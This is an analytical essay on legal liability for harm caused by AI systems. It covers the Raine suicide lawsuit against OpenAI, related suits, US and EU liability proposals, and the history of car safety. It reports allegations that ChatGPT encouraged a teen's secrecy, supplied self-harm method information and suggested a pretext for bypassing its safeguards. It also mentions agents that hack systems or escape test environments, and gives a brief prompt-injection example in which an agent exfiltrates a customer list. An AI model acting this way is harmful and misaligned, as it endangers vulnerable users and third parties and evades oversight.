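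In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines describe Adam's death as the predictable result of choices OpenAI made in designing GPT-4o, the model he used. They say ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI allegedly replaced this refusal with an instruction to let users who raised the subject feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

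The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's dependence on it, gave him information about methods and, when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, urged him to keep his thoughts between the two of them. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

The plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests for a design defect. They argue that an ordinary consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to become a troubled child's confidant and then help him harm himself. They cite ChatGPT's firm refusals of requests that would infringe copyright as evidence that a safer design was feasible. They also claim negligence, so the case could continue even if a judge decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

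OpenAI answered in November 2025. Carrier Management reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use and deliberately got round its safeguards, often by disguising his intentions. OpenAI said the family had quoted selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

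Futurism quotes the central passage, in which OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". These terms would have different effects if a court accepted them. Unauthorised use breaks the rules. Unintended use is a weak defence by itself, as General Motors found in the Larsen case. Unforeseeable use could defeat the claim, while improper use might only reduce the damages. OpenAI kept both outcomes open by adding that the misuse had caused the harm "in whole or in part". Defendants usually list every defence they can think of at this stage, because they may lose any they leave out, so the passage doesn't show which one OpenAI would rely on at trial.

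The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, and objected to its argument that Adam had broken the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

### How strong OpenAI's defence is

Breach of OpenAI's terms is a weaker defence than it may sound. The terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and barred anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. But courts generally don't let a seller use a contract to escape strict liability for personal injury, and California lets minors cancel most of their contracts. The breach would matter mainly as evidence about warnings and how carefully Adam behaved.

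The claim that his use was unforeseeable looks weaker still. If the Raines have described the May 2024 instruction correctly, OpenAI had told its model what to do when a user talked about suicide, so it must have expected that some users would. Long conversations were foreseeable too. OpenAI has said its safeguards can become less reliable in them, and the Raines point out that long conversations are an ordinary way to use ChatGPT.

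They also cite an interview from September 2025, in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He calculated this roughly from the number of suicides worldwide and the share of people who use ChatGPT. The estimate supports the argument that a company with so many users should expect some of them to be in crisis, but it does not show whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths.

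OpenAI has a stronger argument when it disputes causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, which can mean that the defendant did not legally cause the death. Courts make exceptions, for example where the defendant's conduct brought on the person's state of mind. If Adam was at serious risk before he used ChatGPT, his parents have to persuade a jury that its design was still a substantial factor in his death.

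The referrals to help count in OpenAI's favour. A chatbot that repeatedly tells someone to contact a crisis line is safer than one that never does, and a jury could reasonably see more than 100 referrals as a serious effort. But Adam had thousands of exchanges with ChatGPT, and by his last weeks he was sending over 300 messages on some days. Jurors would need the full transcripts, which the public can't read, to know when the referrals came and what the chatbot wrote next. If it gave him a crisis number and then the information he had asked for, the referral would be a poor defence.

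OpenAI's argument about bypassed safeguards also has some force, since a manufacturer who fits a guard to a machine can fairly complain when a user removes it. However, the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested the kind of pretext Adam used. If that is right, the argument is weaker, because OpenAI's own product showed its user how to get around the safeguards.

There is also a respectable case for letting a chatbot keep talking to someone in distress. A flat refusal could leave a lonely person with nobody, and strict rules would also affect novelists, nurses and grieving people. California's second test requires a jury to weigh benefits like these against the danger. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. In a September 2025 letter cited by the Raines, clinicians recommended a middle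 course. They wrote that as soon as a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should explain that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, and direct them to people who can.

Even if a jury decided that Adam had got round the safeguards, that finding might not reduce the damages by much. California compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, which is a more lenient standard than the adult one. The misuse defence would be stronger against a healthy adult who knew the risks and worked hard to defeat a safeguard.

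### Where the case stood in December 2026

No verdict had been reported in *Raine* by early December 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court now handles the case together with other suits over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) dates the order coordinating the first twelve suits to February. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

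Four more people or families sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their lawyers expect these cases to join the others. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father, Charbel, told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

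Coordinating the cases puts the same questions about ChatGPT's design before one judge, but the misuse defence will vary from case to case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which covered eight of the cases. Five of the eight involved the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Only two of the eight involved minors. In the other six, OpenAI can't use the rule about parental permission, and the plaintiffs can't ask a jury to judge the user by the standard for a child.

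### When the victim never used the chatbot

OpenAI can't accuse a victim of misusing ChatGPT if the victim never used it. Suzanne Adams, 83, died in August 2025 at her home in Connecticut. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the suit beside *Raine*.

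Soelberg's estate filed a separate case in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to pause it during the state proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state court would resolve everything, because the state case centres on the killing and the federal one on Soelberg's suicide (Daily Journal (2026)). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

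The two cases rest largely on the same conversations, but the misuse defence works differently in each. Soelberg's conduct counts directly against his own estate, as the customer's carelessness did in the bleach example. His mother did nothing wrong, so OpenAI can't reduce her estate's damages by blaming her. It can still argue that Soelberg's crime was the real cause of her death, or that he should bear most of the blame.

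Someone else's crime often frees a company from liability, unless the company could have foreseen it. Two mass shootings show that OpenAI's liability may depend heavily on what it knew. After one of them, at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

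The other was at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of the dead and injured filed seven suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI gave the attacker a defective product and failed to report her to the authorities, although it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". If OpenAI did flag the account, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

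Developers monitor users to catch misuse, but each warning they record can later become evidence that they foresaw a crime. A company might conclude that it is safer to monitor them less closely. But a duty to report every alarming conversation would lead companies to report many people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers, to the police. California already requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but that duty is based on a relationship with the patient that a chatbot company may not have with its users.

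The families' product-defect claim avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the warning. They would still have to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference, which is difficult when the attacker could have planned the shooting without ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, describes such suits as applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation.

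State governments have brought legal claims that depend less on what any user did. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, the month before its attorney general took Tesla's side in the Autopilot appeal. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. Misuse is a poor defence against that charge, because a false advertisement is still false when a user breaks the terms of use.

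The misuse defence does not answer one of Iowa's claims, which concerns OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states cite the Hugging Face hack, which happened during OpenAI's own test, so the company cannot blame a customer.

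## Proposed and new liability laws

The courts hearing these cases rely mostly on rules that earlier judges developed for cars and factory machines. Several legislators want to replace those rules with statutes. Their proposals differ most on who should pay for harm involving an AI system, both when someone has misused the system and when no one has.

### The American gun law of 2005

Congress has already written a misuse account into law for guns. In the late 1990s New Orleans, Chicago and other cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Between them, the cities claimed that the makers had left out safety features and supplied shops that sold to criminals. In 2005 Congress ended most such suits with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), which shields makers and sellers from civil claims over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of their guns. Its findings come close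 to the strong version of the misuse account, describing the misused guns as products that "function as designed and intended".

Victims can still sue in some situations. The most important are these:

- A seller supplied a gun to someone who was obviously likely to misuse it.
- A maker or seller knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and this led to the harm.
- A defect in the gun directly caused an injury while someone was using it as intended or in a foreseeable way.

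The exception for defects does not apply if someone fired the gun deliberately and doing so was a crime, because the Act then treats that act as the sole cause of the harm. In 2001 Billy Swan, a 13-year-old in Illinois, took the magazine out of his father's Beretta pistol, assumed the gun was empty and pulled the trigger. A bullet left in the chamber killed his friend Josh Adames. Josh's parents argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that stops a pistol from firing without its magazine. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2009, before any jury had considered the design. The shooting counted as criminal misuse because Swan had meant to pull the trigger and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter.

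Congress has also barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from setting rules for guns. The exception for law-breaking has had more effect, though mostly on advertising. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 accused Remington of breaking Connecticut's unfair trade law in how it marketed its rifle. The state's highest court let the case proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

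A law like this for chatbots would probably defeat the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, because the law would treat her son's crime as the only cause, no matter how OpenAI had designed ChatGPT. The Raines' suit would have a better chance, because suicide isn't a crime and breaking a company's terms of use isn't unlawful in itself.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which takes almost the opposite approach. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. OpenAI could no longer avoid a claim under the Act by calling ChatGPT a service.

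The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would give victims four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground. The danger can arise when someone has "used or misused" the system "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", so a developer couldn't win just by showing that the user broke the rules.

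A victim who blames the design normally still has to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable, safer one. Under the bill, the victim doesn't need to propose an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong, provided the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and wasn't due solely to other causes. This inference would help the shop's customer, who can't inspect the chatbot that told her to mix bleach and descaler. But courts have much less experience of what ordinarily makes a chatbot give bad advice than of what makes a bottle explode.

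Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer who intentionally misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, would be liable as if it were the developer. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates a system, even for personal purposes. That would include a fraudster who uses a voice generator to imitate a finance chief. He may have no money, but the bill doesn't make his crime the sole cause of the harm, so his victim could also sue the voice generator's developer.

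This rule gives developers a reason to define the intended use of their products narrowly, since any other use could count as a deployer's misuse. The bill limits this tactic by requiring that the misuse be intentional and by making unenforceable any contract term that unreasonably limits a developer's liability.

A deployer can also owe money without being at fault. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer has to pay what the developer would have owed, and may then try to recover it. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss an innocent deployer from the case. When both are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm it caused. The wording is odd, because that phrase usually means a victim can collect the whole sum from either party.

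Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. Durbin leaves the Senate the same day, so someone else would have to reintroduce it.

### Liability for what agents do

In the autumn of 2026 members of Congress debated liability for harm that AI agents cause without a user's instructions. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley called for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. According to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026), Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents civilly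 and criminally liable for hacking.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes this effort as seeking liability "for the misuse of these systems", then gives attacks by rogue agents as the main example. When an agent attacks someone without instructions, the system has failed. People evidently use the word "misuse" even when describing a proposal to make developers pay for what their own software does.

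On 7 October Lori Trahan, the Democratic representative behind the FRONTIER Act, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. Law360 also describes it as draft legislation in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, and a misuse defence works worst against them.

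The draft SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their notice of a full discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

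A liability rule about unintended actions has to specify whose intention counts. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an email, and an AI agent follows them and sends him a customer list. The criminal intended this, but the developer and the agent's owner didn't. If only the developer's intention counts, the rule covers this attack and much other misuse. If anyone's intention counts, developers would pay only when nobody intended the result, and they would have a new reason to look for an attacker.

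### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make the difference between misuse and failure almost irrelevant for the largest disasters. It is a model bill, written for state legislatures by a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, and it has no force unless a state passes it. It would declare the development and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous. Courts have long put blasting in this category, so a company that blasts rock pays for the damage even if it did everything properly.

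The bill applies if a model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from one developer's models over 12 months can count together toward these thresholds. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

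The bill also doesn't make a user's crime a defence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. The developer could still argue that the model didn't cause the deaths because the attacker had learned everything important from textbooks. The bill exempts ordinary deployers and users only from liability under the bill itself, so the attacker would remain liable under other laws.

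The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories, and that developers use contracts to pass their liability to smaller firms that can't test or repair the models. The bill would void those contracts. There is also an economic argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster even after every reasonable precaution:

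0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing and could ignore the $10 million cost when deciding whether to release the model. Under strict liability, it would have to count that cost and might delay the release.

That reasoning works only if the developer can pay. A company with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion, so it would count the risk as only $2 million a year, and victims would bear the rest. American nuclear law deals with this by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund. The model bill has no such requirement, and insurers tend to exclude losses of this size.

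The bill and the institute's summary also differ on whom they cover. The bill covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, while in the summary that threshold applies to the model itself. The two versions could give different results if a large company caused a disaster with one of its smaller models.

### Protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer developers a shield from liability in exchange for transparency. The shield covers errors an AI product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it in work for a client. To qualify, the developer must publish and update documents that explain how it built and tested the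 model and what the model should do. The shield does not cover recklessness or fraud.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool that misreads a scan, and the patient's losses come to $2 million. If the developer has met the conditions, the patient can sue only the doctor. The doctor has to pay if relying on the tool was careless. If relying on it was reasonable, the patient may get nothing.

Lummis's bill covers far fewer transactions than the gun law but gives more protection within its field. The gun law leaves makers liable for many defects, whereas the bill would excuse the developer for the product's errors. The case for it is that a doctor knows the patient, carries insurance and could choose tools better with proper documentation. Under a related rule in American drug law, a manufacturer that has warned the doctor has generally done enough to warn the patient, but it may still have to pay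 if the drug itself is defective.

The RISE Act will also lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first, and Lummis is retiring too.

State legislators are divided along similar lines. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes product liability bills in Illinois and New York, and other state proposals to protect companies that follow risk-management practices such as NIST's. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant if it had a suitable safety protocol and either accepted the European Union's safety and security requirements or agreed to let a federal agency examine its models. Such protection rewards a developer for its procedures, even if its product turns out to be unsafe.

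MultiState's example of harm without misuse is Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. Existing law could therefore handle a small failure where the deployer was plainly responsible and had ample opportunity to correct its chatbot.

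Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most suits over what their users post. It is less clear that it protects a company whose chatbot writes the harmful text itself.

### The European directive

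The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't rely on the new directive in a suit against a company, because a directive binds only governments until they put it into national law.

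Software is a product under the directive, including AI software used over the internet, so OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service would not help it much in Europe. Information itself is not a product, so European courts may struggle to classify a chatbot's answers, as the Florida judge did in the Character.AI case.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as that by children or an inattentive machine operator. They must also consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer stays responsible for software updates within its control and for failing to provide updates needed for safety.

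The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
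4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

European law treats crimes by outsiders in nearly the opposite way from the American gun law. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the third party's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The directive gives the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the damages.

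The directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover the loss of a job offer because of a biased hiring system.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the remaining cases. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims under national fault rules, which can cover financial loss and discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Future of Life Institute thought the proposal was too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault, and asked for strict liability for general-purpose AI. Industry groups thought new rules were unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission said it expected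 no agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

| Law or proposal | Who pays if a person misuses the system | Who pays if the system does harm unprompted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gun law (PLCAA) | The criminal, with a few exceptions | The maker, if a defect caused the injury | In force since 2005 |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, if the misuse was foreseeable and the product defective; also a deployer who misused it on purpose | The developer, if the product was defective | Senate bill |
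| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and operators of agents, for hacking | The same | Senate bill |
| CLAIM Act | Less clear, because it concerns harm by agents | The developer, whom third parties could sue more easily | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on whose intention counts | The developer, if a third party suffers | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | The developer, if the harm is catastrophic | The same | Model bill |
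| RISE Act | Whoever pays under existing law | The professional who used it, if careless | Senate bill |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, if a defect contributed | The manufacturer, if the product was defective | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | Whoever was at fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The AI LEAD Act is the most likely to help the furniture wholesaler, because it covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. Fake invoices are foreseeable, and requiring a confirmation call is a reasonable alternative design, so the agent's vendor might have to repay the $48,000. The European directive wouldn't help, because the wholesaler is a company and lost only money. The model bill wouldn't either, unless the agent disrupted critical infrastructure.

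### Models that anyone can download

Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have the strongest objection to these laws, because they can't control or recall the copies. A company that sells access can also add the expected cost of claims to its prices, while a developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the person who causes the harm and may stop publishing. Researchers and small firms that never misused a model would then lose the free ones they rely on.

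The American proposals make some allowance for this. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". A companion bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Neither exemption would give developers much protection. People routinely retrain open models to remove their refusals, so that change is foreseeable. A victim could also argue that the model's original abilities contributed to the harm, so the modification wasn't the sole cause.

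The institute's model bill on catastrophes has a separate clause for models with published weights. It makes the developer liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by a version someone else modified. The bill's general rule covers "all catastrophic harm", with no five-year window and no mention of foreseeability. If only the separate clause applied to published models, a company could reduce its liability by publishing its model's weights. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a state that adopts the bill should specify which rule applies to these models.

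Supporters of liability can answer that the publisher makes the most important decision, whether to release the model at all. Before release, it can remove the refusals itself and test what the model can do without them. Many publishers are also large companies that expect some commercial benefit, so they shouldn't all be treated as volunteers. This argument is convincing for a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, but weaker for ordinary fraud, where a developer can predict that some users will be criminals but can do little about it short of keeping the model private.

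The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it is liable for the defects. This places the cost on a business that chose the software and could test it, but it leaves the victim with no company to sue if a criminal downloads a volunteer's model.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish popular open models, and an American court may be unable to make them pay damages. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States, but its provision making deployers pay in an absent developer's place would probably be more effective. A small American firm that builds a product on a free Chinese model could owe everything the developer would have owed. The safest choice for such a firm would be to buy from a solvent American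 company, which would help the largest American developers even though the bill is meant to hold them to account.

### The effect on innovation

Opponents also argue that liability will slow useful work. In the findings of a draft statute he wrote, Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that differing state rules on how developers design, train and release models discourage innovation, especially for start-ups and open-source communities. But he also favours preserving general state law, including the common law under which most injured people sue. He objects mainly to state rules aimed at developers, and less to the idea that a developer may have to compensate someone.

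The AI LEAD Act's sponsors reply, in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their bill only gives companies a reason to make safe systems and doesn't stop them from innovating. They also argue in the bill's findings that product liability would give developers certainty. A single federal standard might eventually provide that certainty, but the bill lets states keep stronger protections, and courts would need years to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative design for a chatbot.

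Medical implants offer better evidence than either side's predictions. Around 1990, after the manufacturer of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from the material. Several suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting in implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers from such lawsuits.

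Many small AI companies depend on a model developer as the implant makers depended on DuPont, so a developer facing large claims might refuse to serve hospitals or schools. The comparison is limited because DuPont sold a general material and didn't design the implants, whereas an AI developer trains the behaviour its customers pay for and often earns a good deal from them.

Galasso and Luo also studied American states that limited the damages patients could win from doctors and hospitals. Medical device patenting fell in response, apparently because doctors facing less liability had less reason to buy devices that made treatment safer. Liability can therefore create demand for safer products as well as discourage suppliers from entering a market. A law that made model developers pay for harm could deter some of them from selling to hospitals, while one that left hospitals and doctors to pay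 could make them more careful about which AI tools they buy.

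## What gets fixed, and whether the account is the cause

Companies, insurers and lawmakers often describe AI harm as misuse, but this doesn't show that the description determines what gets fixed. A company might fix whatever is cheap to fix and then choose a description that fits. Or criminals might really cause most of the harm, in which case it would be accurate to blame them and sensible to aim the fixes at them.

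If the misuse account affects what gets fixed, repairs should correlate more strongly with the account than with the number or severity of incidents. Repairs should also change when the account changes, even if the hazard stays the same.

Suppose three wholesalers lose money to fake invoices, the police record three frauds, and the vendor does not change its payment agent. A fourth wholesaler loses the same amount, a newspaper calls it a design fault, and the vendor adds a confirmation step within a month. The newspaper's description probably prompted the change, though the vendor might have acted because the losses had reached four. AI agents are too new to have a long record of such cases, but there is a long record for cars.

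### Drivers, roads and cars before 1966

Until the 1960s, Americans who wanted safer roads tried mainly to improve roads and drivers. In *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Weingroff (2021) writes that carmakers supported this work for decades while making cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Safety campaigners often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel". According to the University of Delaware Library, the big carmakers were still blaming driver error and poor roads when Congress took up road safety in 1966.

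The missing fixes were public knowledge. Ford had advertised a range of safety features in 1956, but the model sold badly and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitch. In 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, wrote that people already knew how to make cars safer.

The lawyer Ralph Nader made the same case in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He attacked the design of the Chevrolet Corvair and the National Safety Council, which campaigned heavily across the country for careful driving. He argued that the car and insurance industries paid for such groups because slogans cost less than safer vehicles.

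Nader didn't claim that drivers were blameless. He told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that even drivers who were drunk or looking out of the window, and the people they hit, should have "a second line of defense". He also cited government researchers who had found that most crashes involved ordinary, responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

Congress passed a vehicle safety law that summer, by 76 votes to none in the Senate and 317 to none in the House on first passage. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, together with a second law on state road-safety programmes. The government thus changed what got fixed without first settling what caused most crashes. Johnson admitted at the ceremony that nobody knew for certain whether more crashes came from faulty brakes, soft road edges, drunk drivers or deer.

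This fits the test fairly well. Cars and drivers in 1966 were much like those of 1965, and the carmakers still had the same financial reasons to resist. But the hazard had changed somewhat, because yearly deaths had risen from about 36,000 in 1961 to 51,000 in 1966. The rising toll alone might have forced Congress to act, but it doesn't explain why Congress turned to vehicles. In 1937 about 38,000 people died, at more than twice the 1966 rate per mile, and the usual response was still to improve drivers and roads.

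A scandal helped too. General Motors had hired private detectives to look for embarrassing facts about Nader, and two men followed him into a Senate building. When the subcommittee's staff director heard about it, he told the chairman that he thought a strong safety bill had just passed. Public anger at the company may therefore explain part of what would otherwise be credited to a better account of crashes.

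### Repairs that don't depend on blame

Johnson chose William Haddon, a physician, to run the new safety agencies. Haddon later became known for a grid that lists what could change in the people, the vehicle and the surroundings before, during and after a crash. People can fill it in without first deciding who was at fault. The same grid works for the case of the wholesaler's $48,000.

| Stage | People | The payment agent | Surroundings |
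|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | The clerk checks every change of bank details | The agent can't change details until someone has phoned the supplier | An email filter removes fake invoices |
| During the payment | A manager approves large sums | The agent holds payments to new accounts for a day | The bank checks that the name matches the account |
| After the payment | The clerk reports the loss at once | The agent's log shows which email it relied on | The bank tries to recall the money and the police look for the fraudster |

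Someone who blames only the fraudster will think first of the filter and the police. The one-day delay is easier to overlook, although it would also catch some payments that the agent sent to the wrong account without a fraudster's involvement.

### How many lives safer cars saved

Death rates don't show whether the change of approach worked. About 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove in 1921, compared with 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. The rate fell by a little over 3% a year before the vehicle law and by about 3% a year after it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced deaths at all, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Later researchers mostly found that this effect was too small to cancel the benefit.

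The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates the benefit differently, by using a statistical model to combine evaluations of individual technologies. According to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, the agency began these evaluations in 1975 and had covered nearly all the life-saving technologies by 2014. The estimated total for 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved, more than half of them by seat belts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015).

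NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer, higher estimate of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019, a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. Without the safer vehicles that NHTSA credits with preventing another 40,000 deaths, the rate would have been about 2.3. By NHTSA's numbers, then, safer vehicles roughly halved the death rate, while other changes brought it down from 5.5 to 2.3. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving are likely candidates.

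NHTSA was also evaluating its own rules, and its announcement credits them with saving all 860,000 lives. But the research behind it, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes 63% of the net benefits to the federal vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) and the rest to equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily. Some of that voluntary adoption may have followed from the new way of thinking about crashes. After 1966 carmakers faced worried buyers, and after the Larsen ruling of 1968 they could also face lawsuits over injuries that a better design would have reduced.

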